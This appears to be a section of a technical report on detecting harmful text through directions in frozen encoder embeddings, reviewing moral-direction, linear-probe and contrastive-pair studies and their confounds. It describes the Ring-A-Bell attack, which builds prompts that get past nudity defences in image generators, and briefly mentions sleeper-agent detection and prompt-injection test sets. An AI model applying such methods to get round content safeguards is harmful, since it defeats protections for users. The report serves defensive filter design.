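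Whoever writes the pairs has to choose whether to contrast a concept with its opposite or with its absence. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) illustrate the choice with film reviews. "This film is wonderful" can be paired with its opposite, "This film is awful", or with a sentence that gives no opinion, "This film lasts two hours". Let $\mu_+$, $\mu_-$ and $\mu_0$ be the average vectors of the positive, negative and neutral sentences. The two directions are then $\mu_+-\mu_-$ and $\mu_+-\mu_0$, which coincide only if $\mu_0$ lies on the line between $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues studied conceptors, which are filters that keep several directions at different strengths. Conceptors fitted to two opposites strengthened the expression of either one more consistently than those fitted to the presence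 and absence of a concept.

That result favours opposites for steering, but most of the text a filter receives is neither violent nor peaceful. On a scale from violent to peaceful, a recipe or a weather report may well fall near the middle, where the midpoint threshold is. If the harmless examples are ordinary texts instead, the recipe belongs at the harmless end. Contrasting a concept's presence with its absence therefore seems the better starting point for filtering, though I know of no direct comparison for harmful text.

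Using everything else as the harmless side also has a drawback. Scherbakov and colleagues explain that subtracting the average of many other emotions, most of them negative, from "calm" gives a direction that mostly separates pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones. This direction also changes whenever someone adds an emotion to the set. Setting "calm" against "anxious" gives a more specific direction. They conclude that the direction is defined by the pair, not by the concept alone.

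This can change which texts a filter flags. With the invented encoder from the previous section, the contrast between violent and peaceful scenes gave the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the filter wrongly flagged the description of surgery. If the developer instead uses the surgery text, at (4, 3, 3), as the harmless half of both pairs, the direction changes. The average violent scene is at (4, 5, 1.5), so the difference is (0, 2, −1.5) and the new direction is (0, 0.8, −0.6), about 50 degrees from the old one. The violent scenes now score 2.6 and 3.6, surgery scores 0.6, and the peaceful scenes score 0.2 and −0.4. A threshold of 1.85, halfway between the violent average and surgery, correctly separates the two violent scenes from the other three texts.

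But the other harmful text, at (1,1,6), now scores −2.8, by far the lowest of all, so it looks safer than any peaceful scene. Under the old direction, it was indistinguishable from one. Its score fell because surgery has a higher third coordinate than the violent scenes, so a high value there now lowers the score, even though that coordinate is what makes this text harmful.

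## Do harmful concepts appear as directions in frozen encoders?

Harmful text has no equivalent of "she" and "he", so the gender results don't show whether harm has a direction. Some of the earliest evidence comes from work on right and wrong in general. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, first applied the gender method of Bolukbasi and colleagues to things people should and shouldn't do. The full study appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2022.

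### A direction for right and wrong

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) found it difficult to define pairs of right and wrong actions, so they used sets of verbs instead in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. They chose 64 verbs: 24 friendly ones such as "hug" and "thank", 24 harmful ones such as "murder" and "slander", and 16 others such as "eat", "lie" and "travel". They put each verb into ten questions, such as "Should I ...?" and "Is it okay to ...?", and averaged the ten embeddings to get one vector per verb. The encoder was Sentence-BERT, a version of the language model BERT tuned to produce useful sentence embeddings. They used the first principal component of the 64 vectors as the moral direction.

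Centring preserves the direction here, unlike in the earlier example, because it subtracts only the average of all the verbs and leaves the friendly and harmful ones on opposite sides. Two groups of equal size a distance $D$ apart add $D^2/4$ to the variance along the line between them, so that line becomes the first component if $D$ is large enough.

The first component explained 25.64% of the variance, compared with an average of 14.73% for verbs drawn at random from the 1,000 most common in English. This gap is weak evidence for a moral direction, because picking verbs from two extremes increases the variance between them. The correlations between the random sets' first components and human judgements are more informative. Two of the three sets gave 0.64 and 0.60, although the verbs weren't chosen for their morality, and the third gave −0.01. So morality is often one of the main ways common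 verbs differ in this encoder, but a developer can't rely on PCA to find it without choosing suitable examples. The exact choice of suitable examples seems to matter little, since a second hand-picked set, with no verbs in common with the first, gave a first component that correlated with the original at 0.92.

The human judgements came from 29 participants at a German university and 234 crowd workers in ten countries, who answered yes or no to questions such as "Should I kill time?" Their answers correlated with the moral direction at 0.78 for the first group and 0.79 for the second. Nearly every verb in the survey was also among the 64 that defined the direction, so these correlations are better evidence of how the encoder handles context ("kill time" against "kill people") than of how it handles new verbs. The table gives examples, with all scores scaled to run from −1 (wrong) to 1 (right).

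| Action | Moral direction | University group | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

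The direction handles "killing time" well, unlike a list of banned words. But it places "eating meat" right next to "eating humans", even though the crowd workers mostly approved of eating meat. Filters commonly have this problem with safety-adjacent text, and here no threshold can catch "helping a thief" without also blocking "eating meat".

Schramowski and colleagues also tested the direction on 966 pairs of statements from an existing collection, in which a small change makes an action acceptable or unacceptable. In one pair, someone shoots at a paper target or at a person. The direction gave the acceptable statement the higher score in 84.16% of pairs, without any training on the collection. That is impressive for a direction built from single verbs, but comparing two versions of a statement is easier than judging one on its own. In the earlier example of ten harmless texts that each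 had a harmful version one step higher, comparing pairs would be 100% accurate, while the AUC for single texts was only about 0.6.

### An early filter

The group then used the direction to filter the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. GPT-2 writes one token at a time, choosing from a pool of likely candidates. The filter attached each candidate to the text so far, scored the result with Sentence-BERT and removed the candidates that brought the score below a threshold. It always kept at least five so GPT-2 could continue. GPT-2 stayed unchanged, and the filter needed no access to its internal activations.

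A separate toxicity detector then rated ten continuations of each of 100,000 prompts. Toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation 71% of the time without the filter and 31% of the time with the filter at a threshold of zero. For harmless prompts, the rate fell from 29% to 7%. The unfiltered figures are from the group's own run, in which GPT-2 chose from a larger pool of candidates than in the original benchmark. The group also recomputed the unfiltered rates from the benchmark's own GPT-2 data and got 87% for toxic prompts and 47% for harmless ones, which would have exaggerated the filter's effect if used as the baseline.

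GPT-2 is long obsolete, so these percentages are now mainly of historical interest. But the experiment showed that a direction in one frozen encoder can control a different model's output, and that a direction for right and wrong is useful against rude and hateful language, even though nobody had built it for that purpose.

### Which encoders have a moral direction?

The result depends on the encoder. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) repeated the procedure in English, Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. When they averaged the token vectors from ordinary encoders, the correlation with human judgements in English was −0.13 for an English-only model, −0.30 for the multilingual model XLM-R and 0.65 for a multilingual version of BERT. Correlations were no better in most of the other languages, except Chinese, where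 a Chinese-only model reached 0.70. After the researchers tuned the encoders on pairs of sentences that imply or contradict each other, the correlations rose to between 0.74 and 0.86 in all five languages.

The untuned encoders may still have a moral direction. Their first principal component may reflect something else, like word frequency or sentence form, and a method that uses labels could find a moral direction that accounts for less of the variance. Tuning on contradictions probably makes differences in meaning, including moral ones, account for more of the variance.

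Even the tuned encoders relied heavily on single words. Hämmerl and colleagues scored film subtitles in two languages and inspected the translations whose scores differed most. The English sentence "Traitors like you!" got a positive score, probably because of "like you". XLM-R scored "Pure poison" at −0.69 but its German translation, "Pures Gift", at 0.65, most likely because of the English word "gift". German sentences about strangling also often got strongly positive scores. These are the worst cases among many sentences, so they don't show how common such errors are. Negation was also a problem, so when the researchers gave the encoders a questionnaire about moral values, they removed "not" and "never" from the statements and reversed the scores by hand.

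### Ermellino and colleagues' test across domains

A linear probe uses labels, so it can find a direction that PCA would miss. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, trained linear probes on many kinds of harmful text. They used four frozen encoders and four small decoders (text-generating models) with one to three billion parameters. The encoders were BERT without sentence tuning and three models built for search and text comparison (BGE, GTE and UAE).

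For each kind of text, they took 250 safe and 250 unsafe examples and recorded the vectors at every layer of the model. They computed an LDA direction at each layer, used it to score 100 further texts, and kept the layer with the highest AUC. They then trained two linear probes on that layer, a logistic regression and a support vector machine (a classifier that leaves the widest possible margin between the classes), and tested both on the remaining texts. The results hardly changed across four runs with different random splits.

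Most of the English test sets came from PolyGuard, a collection of requests that follow or break the policies of eight domains, such as finance and education. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about social groups, many of them hateful without slurs. Another set contains prompt injections, which are inputs written to override a model's instructions.

Ermellino and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the probe flags. The table compares the scores of the smallest encoder and the largest decoder, each averaged over the two probes, with the score of the best of five guard models. Guard models are language models that companies have trained to recognise unsafe text.

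| Test set | BERT | Llama 3.2 3B | Best guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.955 | 0.990 | 0.875 |
| Law | 0.909 | 0.979 | 0.801 |
| Education | 0.851 | 0.925 | 0.787 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.848 | 0.957 | 0.879 |
| Code | 0.752 | 0.964 | 0.647 |
| Social media (messaging) | 0.716 | 0.794 | 0.699 |
| Prompt injection | 0.808 | 0.874 | 0.683 |
| Implicit hate (ToxiGen) | 0.688 | 0.744 | 0.668 |

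If half of the texts are harmful, an F1 of 0.688 is only slightly better than the 0.667 a filter would get by flagging everything. Half of that filter's flags would be correct, and it would miss nothing. AUC is more informative here, because flagging everything gives 0.5. BERT's best layers reached an AUC of 0.79 on implicit hate, compared with 0.91 on social media and at least 0.97 on education and human resources. So BERT's vectors contain a direction that is weakly related to implicit hate.

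With 5,000 training examples per class instead of 250, logistic regression on the encoder UAE improved from 0.73 to 0.78 on implicit hate, slightly above Llama's 0.77. The encoders may therefore seem to lack a direction partly because 500 examples in total are too few to estimate it.

The multilingual results are weaker. Ermellino and colleagues trained separate probes for 16 languages other than English, with 200 examples each. Logistic regression on Llama 3.2 3B scored between 0.75 for Arabic and 0.84 for German. On BERT it scored between 0.60 for Russian and 0.74 for Spanish. In five languages the BERT score was below 0.667, which is what a filter that flags everything would score if about half the prompts are harmful. BERT's low scores aren't surprising, since the version they used was trained on English. The results suggest using a multilingual model to filter other languages.

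In BERT, the input layer did almost as well as the best layer on most of the test sets, with an AUC of 0.90 against 0.91 on social media and 0.91 against 0.92 on prompt injection. A token's vector at the input layer doesn't yet depend on the words around it, so the probes there relied mostly on vocabulary. Implicit hate was the exception, with an AUC of 0.73 at the input layer and 0.79 at the top.

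### What "a single direction" means here

A good probe score shows that a flat boundary separates safe from unsafe text well, but it doesn't show that harm occupies a single direction, which the paper's title seems to suggest. Any linear classifier for two classes has exactly one weight vector, and LDA for two classes also returns one direction. The score would look the same if harm occupied ten directions and the probe had found a useful mixture of them.

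Ermellino and colleagues also fitted a new direction for every domain and language, reasoning that what counts as unsafe depends on the context. They don't report how well the finance direction detects hate speech, or whether the German and Spanish directions are similar, so their results are compatible with either one universal direction or dozens of unrelated ones. Decoders, at least, seem to fall between these extremes. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found separate but partly overlapping directions for six kinds of moral concern, with an average cosine of 0.26.

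Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained harm probes on 450 prompts in four decoders and applied them unchanged to later versions of the same models. Further training had rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC changed by less than 0.03. On prompts from other sources, however, the probes flagged as harmful 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful.

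### Comparing probes with language models

The comparison with guard models was also uneven. The probes were built using 500 examples from the collection they were tested on, while the guard models used none and relied on their developers' definition of harm. One of them, Google's ShieldGemma, had an F1 of 0.000 in finance and law, probably because it is designed to detect things like threats and harassment rather than requests that break a financial rule. Even with the 500 examples, BERT did worse than the guard model Granite Guardian on cybersecurity. Still, the comparison supports the idea that a few hundred examples of one's own policy can be more useful than a large model trained on someone else's.

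Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) tested the language models under more favorable conditions in *CG-Probes*, a study of cancer patients' questions. They wanted to detect questions that a hospital's chatbot should pass on to a doctor. With oncologists, they defined three scales from 0 to 2. Medical urgency runs from "I have a cough" to a patient who can't breathe, psychological urgency runs from no distress to suicidal intent, and topic sensitivity measures how emotionally heavy the subject is, whatever the tone.

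This study is also one of the closest tests of the method described at the start of this report, since it uses difference of means, contrastive pairs and frozen encoders. The researchers took real Czech search queries from a cancer centre and had a language model rewrite harmless queries as urgent ones, keeping the topic, length and tone. For each urgency scale, they averaged about 400 differences between urgent and harmless queries. If a query had no harmless partner, they subtracted an average of harmless queries instead, usually on the same topic.

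Two oncologists graded 90 real queries, and the researchers measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. For medical urgency, the best direction reached 0.65, while the two oncologists agreed with each other at 0.78. For psychological urgency, the figures were 0.81 and 0.96. Two open language models, given the definitions and twelve examples in their prompt, scored 0.64 and 0.72 on medical urgency and 0.76 and 0.89 on psychological urgency. Neither model differed from the directions by a statistically significant amount, but 90 queries are too few to rule out a moderate gap. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, was clearly better on psychological urgency, at 0.98. These results suggest that a direction is roughly as good as a mid-sized language model prompted with definitions and examples, and its measured throughput was about 30 times that of the smaller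 open model.

Topic sensitivity reached only 0.49, compared with 0.82 for the oncologists. Řeháček and colleagues had no pairs on matching topics for this scale, and they attribute the low result to the pairs rather than to the absence of such a direction.

The results also depended on whether the researchers added an instruction to the text. Three of the four encoders accept an instruction, which is a sentence describing what the embedding is for. Without an instruction, the kappa for medical urgency was between 0.21 and 0.34 in all four encoders. With one that described medical urgency, it was between 0.61 and 0.65 in those three. Developers usually train such encoders for search, where topic matters more than urgency, and the instruction seems to shift that balance without changing any weights. Schramowski and colleagues had put their verbs into questions like "Should I ...?" for a similar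 reason.

For psychological urgency, a general instruction raised the kappa from 0.67 to 0.81 in one encoder but lowered it from 0.62 to 0.09 in another. The 0.81 is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of 13 combinations of encoder and instruction, chosen on the same 90 queries used to measure it. The improvement for medical urgency is easier to trust because it appeared in all three encoders. Whether a concept is a direction in a frozen encoder can therefore depend on the wording around the text, so a developer has to settle on that wording before computing the direction.

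### Does changing the direction change anything else?

Good classification shows that a probe can detect harm from an encoder's vectors. Ermellino and colleagues also wanted to show that their direction plays a causal role. They took the vectors of correctly classified harmful texts, subtracted a multiple of the direction, and ran the same probe on the results. The probe labeled nearly all of them "safe" once the multiple reached about 4, while subtracting random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

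The probe had to respond in this way. It computes $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and calls a text unsafe if the result is positive. Subtracting $\alpha$ times the unit vector $\hat w=w/\lVert w\rVert$ gives

$$f(x-\alpha\hat w)=w\cdot x+b-\alpha\,\frac{w\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}=f(x)-\alpha\lVert w\rVert.$$

The score falls in proportion to $\alpha$, so every text becomes "safe" once $\alpha$ exceeds its distance from the boundary. In the invented encoder, violent scene A scored 6.2 and the threshold was 3.9, so subtracting 2.4 times the direction is enough to make the scene "safe". This would work equally well for a meaningless probe, such as one trained to recognise texts with an even number of letters.

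The random directions fail because they are nearly orthogonal to $\hat w$, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.03 in BERT's 768 dimensions. A random direction changes the score only about 3% as much as $\hat w$ does, and half of the time it makes the text look more harmful. The experiment measures how far harmful texts lie from the probe's boundary. It can't show that the model uses the direction, because its result doesn't depend on the model's later layers or output.

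A real test has to use something other than the probe. An encoder produces only vectors, but in a text-to-image generator, a second component turns the text encoder's vectors into a picture. In *SafeText*, Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025) used such pictures to find out which property of a prompt's embedding makes the picture harmful. Their main method retrains the text encoder, so it isn't evidence about frozen encoders, but one experiment directly altered the original encoder's embeddings.

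One experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022, and 1,000 prompts describing pornographic images. It compared turning each prompt's embedding without changing its length to lengthening the embedding without turning it. For a fair comparison, both changes had the same limit on how far they could move the embedding. An image detector counted the exposed body parts in the generated images. At a distance of 20, turning the embedding removed 99.3% of the nudity, and lengthening it removed 35.7%.

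The harmful content of a picture therefore depends much more on the embedding's direction than on its length, as we would expect if concepts are directions. This slightly favours cosine similarity over the dot product for scoring prompts to such a generator.

It is much weaker evidence for a direction that represents nudity, because Hu and colleagues didn't turn the embeddings away from any particular concept. A large enough turn makes the embedding stand for something else, and most other things contain no nudity. For example, a prompt for a nude portrait might produce a picture of a tractor, which removes the nudity only by replacing the whole portrait. Both kinds of change also had a large effect on the pictures from harmless prompts, which shows the same lack of precision. Isolating a direction for nudity would require turning the embeddings away from it and comparing the results with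 equally large turns in random directions, on both harmful and harmless prompts.

Ring-A-Bell, an attack that Hu and colleagues tested their method against, comes closer to this. It takes pairs of prompts, one with words for the unsafe concept and one with their antonyms, and averages the differences between their embeddings. The resulting vector is the difference-of-means direction from contrastive pairs, used here to generate harmful images. Ring-A-Bell adds it to the embedding of an unsafe prompt and searches for a string of tokens whose embedding is close to the sum. If the vector carries the concept, the prompts found this way should be harder to defend against than ordinary ones.

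Of the six existing defences that Hu and colleagues compared, three did worse against Ring-A-Bell's prompts than against ordinary unsafe prompts, and three did better. ESD and MACE are versions of Stable Diffusion retrained to avoid nudity. ESD removed 68% of the nudity for Ring-A-Bell's prompts and 83% for ordinary unsafe prompts, while MACE removed 96% and 89%. The search for tokens may lose part of the vector's effect, so we can't tell from these figures whether the direction itself represents nudity.

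## Does the difference between harmful and harmless text capture harm or something else?

A difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts. If the harmful texts are also longer, the direction partly represents length. Suppose an encoder's first coordinate represents harm and its second represents length, with the harmful examples at (1,3) and the harmless ones at (0,0). The difference is (1,3), so the unit direction is (0.32, 0.95), which is mostly length. A long harmless text at (0,3) then scores 2.85, and a short harmful one at (1,0) scores 0.32. With the threshold at 1.58, midway between the scores of the two sets, the filter misclassifies both. A developer wouldn't notice these errors if the harmful texts in the test data were also the long ones.

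Text length affects the embeddings of some real encoders. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words, measured the average cosine between different comments, and repeated this with longer excerpts of up to 150 words. In the encoder DeBERTa, the average rose from 0.904 to 0.968. In BGE, one of the encoders that Ermellino and colleagues tested, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612, while in mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. BGE's embeddings of longer comments were also closer in direction to the average comment embedding. A developer who compares long harmful texts with short harmless ones in BGE will therefore probably get a direction that partly measures length. Length should affect the direction less in mpnet.

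### Why safe examples alone aren't enough

Topic is harder to balance than length because harmful prompts tend to be about different things than harmless ones. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) mostly avoided this problem by scoring chatbots' responses instead of prompts, since two responses to the same question share a topic even if only one is safe.

Kadadekar kept the BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, and the PKU-SafeRLHF response pairs in which human annotators had judged one response safe and the other unsafe. The third dataset, Aegis 2.0, is weaker evidence because its labels came from a jury of language models and its prompts weren't matched. The study used four frozen encoders: the small sentence encoders MiniLM and mpnet, and two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. All responses to a prompt went into the same split, so no test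 prompt appeared in training.

Kadadekar mainly wanted to test a shortcut that needs no harmful examples, only safe text, which is easy to collect. The developer averages the embeddings of known safe responses and scores each new response by its cosine similarity to that average. A recently proposed detector uses this score to find sleeper agents, which are models that misbehave only when a trigger appears.

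The shortcut fails because an average is a location, and a location doesn't fix a direction. Let every embedding have length one, let $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ be the averages of the safe and unsafe responses, and let $e=\mu_s/\lVert\mu_s\rVert$. The average score of the safe responses minus that of the unsafe ones is

$$\mu_s\cdot e-\mu_u\cdot e=\lVert\mu_s\rVert-\mu_u\cdot e.$$

Safe examples determine $\lVert\mu_s\rVert$ and $e$, but they leave $\mu_u$ open. If the unsafe average is at $b\,e$, the gap is $\lVert\mu_s\rVert-b$, which is positive for small $b$ and negative for large $b$. Both cases are possible, since $\lVert\mu_s\rVert$ is below 1 unless all the safe embeddings are identical. With the difference of means as the direction, the same calculation gives

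$$\mu_s\cdot(\mu_s-\mu_u)-\mu_u\cdot(\mu_s-\mu_u)=\lVert\mu_s-\mu_u\rVert^2,$$

which can't be negative.

For example, two safe responses at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) average to (0.8, 0), so each scores 0.8 along the first coordinate. Unsafe responses at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) would score 0.6, as the developer hoped. But unsafe responses at (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28) would score 0.96 and look safer than the safe ones. This can easily happen when safe and unsafe responses share a topic and the unsafe ones stay closer to it. In Kadadekar's data, the safe and unsafe averages pointed in similar directions, with cosines between 0.825 and 0.999.

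The table shows the AUC of each score, with the range over the four encoders. Length and style don't depend on the encoder, so they have only one value per dataset.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the safe average | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Response length | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| 12 style features | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
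| Difference of means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

On the two datasets with human labels, the safe average scored between 0.457 and 0.545, which is close to guessing. It was clearly worse than guessing on Aegis, where unsafe responses tended to score as safer than safe ones. Flipping the sign would correct this on Aegis but make BeaverTails worse, and the developer would need labelled unsafe responses to know which sign to use. On the same data and embeddings, the difference of means reached 0.588 to 0.738, and the linear probe, a logistic regression, reached 0.632 to 0.843.

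A developer who has only safe examples could subtract the average of unlabelled responses instead. If a share $\pi$ of these are unsafe, their average is $\mu_m=(1-\pi)\mu_s+\pi\mu_u$, and

$$\mu_s-\mu_m=\pi(\mu_s-\mu_u).$$

The direction is right, but the signal shrinks in proportion to $\pi$, the fraction of unlabelled responses that are unsafe. When about half were unsafe, this method recovered much of the advantage of the difference of means. With 5% unsafe, the AUC fell to between 0.460 and 0.563. The formula assumes that the safe responses in both samples have the same average, but the two averages differed by 0.64 to 1.40 times the gap between safe and unsafe, far more than the signal of 0.05 times the gap. Using labelled unsafe responses, between 80 and 634 depending on the dataset, worked much better, with an AUC of 0.571 to 0.791.

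A developer who starts from harmful examples keeps more of the signal. Subtracting the average of the unlabelled traffic from the average of the harmful examples gives $(1-\pi)(\mu_u-\mu_s)$, which is 95% of the full difference when 5% of the traffic is harmful. But ordinary traffic is mostly about other topics, so the result would also include differences in topic.

### How much of the score comes from style and topic?

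The twelve style features are simple properties of a response, such as length, word variety, punctuation and whether it contains a list or opens with a refusal. A logistic regression on these features did better than the safe average in every encoder and dataset. It also came close to the difference of means in the weakest cases. In MiniLM, for instance, the difference of means scored 0.588 on BeaverTails and 0.668 on PKU-SafeRLHF, about 0.03 above the style features on each.

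The linear probe is a fairer comparison for the style features, because both use logistic regression. The probe's lead is larger, at 0.07 to 0.13 on BeaverTails and 0.09 to 0.20 on PKU-SafeRLHF, so the embeddings seem to contain information about safety that the style features lack. Some of that information could still be subtler style, such as formality or tone. Refusals explain little, since phrases like "I cannot" opened at most 5.1% of the safe responses in any dataset, and removing refusals changed the AUC of the difference of means by no more than 0.015.

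Prompts were a much larger confound. Before matching, Kadadekar predicted whether a response was safe from the embedding of its prompt alone. The AUC was 0.679 to 0.731 on BeaverTails and 0.741 to 0.831 on PKU-SafeRLHF. These scores are higher than those the difference of means got from the responses themselves after matching. Some questions are more likely to get bad answers, so a filter can score well on unmatched data by recognising the question.

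After matching, the prompt-only AUC fell to between 0.522 and 0.548 on BeaverTails. On PKU-SafeRLHF it was exactly 0.5, because every prompt comes with one safe and one unsafe response. On Aegis, which has no such matching, prompts alone reached 0.621 to 0.649, so the high numbers for Aegis in the table are probably somewhat inflated. Making sure that no prompt appears in both the training and test data doesn't solve this problem, because a test question about making weapons can be new and still resemble the weapons questions in the training data.

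Kadadekar also applied each direction to the other two datasets. The difference of means stayed above chance in all 24 combinations of encoder and datasets, with an AUC of 0.532 to 0.698. Directions from BeaverTails scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on PKU-SafeRLHF than that dataset's own directions, and directions from PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better on BeaverTails than BeaverTails' own. Transfer between these two datasets is a fairly easy test because overlapping teams created them. Directions from Aegis reached only 0.532 to 0.579 on the other two datasets, possibly because they relied partly on prompts, though the different labelling could also explain it.

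An AUC of 0.7 is also less useful than it may sound. Kadadekar set a threshold that passed at most 5% of the unsafe responses in a validation set, then counted how many safe test responses passed. An uninformative score would pass about 5% of them.

| Share of safe responses accepted | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the safe average | 4–8% | 4–6% | 0–5% |
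| Difference of means | 7–10% | 15–26% | 19–29% |

Even in the best case, the difference of means would block 71% of the safe responses. Kadadekar concludes that such scores are "diagnostics, not filters". The test is harder than most real traffic, because every safe response from the two matched datasets answers a question that also received an unsafe answer. But these are the cases in which a filter has to distinguish harm from topic.

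### What probes learned from unmatched prompts

Most work on detecting harmful prompts compares harmful prompts with ordinary ones, and the two sets differ in much more than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined what linear probes learn from such data. They trained a support vector machine on the last token's activation vector, using Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

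Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. The team then trained probes on one of two harmful collections, with everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset as the harmless examples, and tested them on new harmful collections. The probes caught 0% to 31% of the prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench.

These rates are far lower than random guessing would produce. Probes trained on a collection called ForbiddenQuestions did worst, catching at most 15% of AdvBench's harmful prompts. A plausible reason is that Alpaca consists largely of commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". AdvBench's harmful prompts are also commands, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would label them harmless.

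Wang and colleagues tested this kind of explanation with three controlled datasets:

- **Same sentence, harmless content.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each prompt and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful prompts wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions.
- **Same harmless content, different sentence.** GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions. The probes now correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.
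- **Alarming words, harmless meaning.** XSTest is a collection that includes safe prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about killing a Python process (a running program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these.

The team concluded that the probes had learned trigger words and phrasing typical of instructions. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, also supported this conclusion, since its accuracy was usually above 95% on the original collections.

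The first two experiments may overstate the role of phrasing. GPT-4o had to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the harmful words, and one example in its instructions turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes". So some of the harmless versions must have been nonsense, and a probe trained on fluent text has no good way to classify nonsense. Paraphrasing probably made many of these versions more natural as well as changing their structure. The XSTest result doesn't have this problem, because people wrote those prompts to make sense.

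The results also don't show that the models lack a representation of harm. When the team asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts. The models had this information, but the probe didn't have to use it, because sentence structure and vocabulary already separated the two collections in the training data.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop in the probes' AUC, from 1.0 to below 0.10, when the words that best predicted the label were removed. This is strong evidence that the probes depended on vocabulary, but an AUC that low is strange. Guessing would give about 0.5, while these probes almost always ranked harmless prompts as more harmful than the harmful ones. Perhaps the words left in the harmful prompts were ones the probes associated with harmless text.

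A probe trained to detect harmful text may instead learn which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary text. Eleven of them contained only malicious or only benign text, so recognising one of these datasets was enough to know the label. A separate classifier could identify the dataset from the activations with 89% accuracy. Holding out a whole dataset from training lowered the probes' AUC by 8 to 16.5 points, depending on the model. Neither reweighting the examples nor projecting out the directions that identify the dataset closed this gap. The dataset and safety directions partly overlapped, so it seems better to balance the data before computing a direction than to repair the direction afterwards.

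With balanced data, probes can clearly outperform word counts. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, which pairs each type of safe prompt with unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, and tested them on types left out of training. The probes reached an AUC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. But on prompts from other sources, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text-only classifier 0.640, so the advantage nearly vanished in one of the four models.

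### Designing better pairs

A developer can remove many of these confounds by writing the harmless half of each pair as a small edit of the harmful half. SafeDIG, the method in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, does this with the minimal rewrites of image prompts described earlier. It uses the prompt's text and harm category to find the phrase that makes the prompt harmful. If the harm is confined to that phrase, SafeDIG uses a template to replace the phrase with a harmless one. Otherwise, it rewrites the prompt more cautiously and keeps the context. For example, an explicit sexual prompt becomes a fashion portrait of the same person in the same style.

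Such rewrites balance sentence structure as well as subject, style and usually length. They also remove the most obvious differences between datasets, since both texts in a pair start from the same prompt. In the example at the start of this section, the partner of a harmful text at (1,3) would be at (0,3) instead of (0,0). The difference would be (1,0), which has no length component.

But the words that carry the harm still differ, because the edit replaces them. If every violent prompt contains "blood" or "stab" and no rewrite does, a direction for those words separates the prompts from their rewrites as well as a direction for violence does. SafeDIG describes the difference as "an empirical safety-contrast signal rather than a perfectly isolated safety vector".

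*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) splits a harmful instruction into a sentence frame, an action and an object, then fills the same frame with a harmless action and object. "Write a tutorial on how to build a bomb" might become "Write a tutorial on how to build a bookshelf". This removes the differences in sentence pattern that Wang and colleagues' probes detected instead of harm, but the topic still changes along with the harm.

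*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard model, pairs harmful text with harmless text that keeps the topic and as much of the alarming vocabulary as possible and changes only the intent. For example, a question about picking a neighbour's lock could become one about picking your own lock after losing the key. Such pairs address the problem with trigger words, but intent then depends on a few words about purpose, which anyone can add to a harmful request.

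Contrastive pairs can occasionally avoid alarming words on both sides. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) shows a picture of a cliff edge with questions that differ in one ordinary word, such as "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" This works because the picture supplies the danger. Nothing in the text alone marks "beyond" as harmful, so the method is of little use for text-only filtering.

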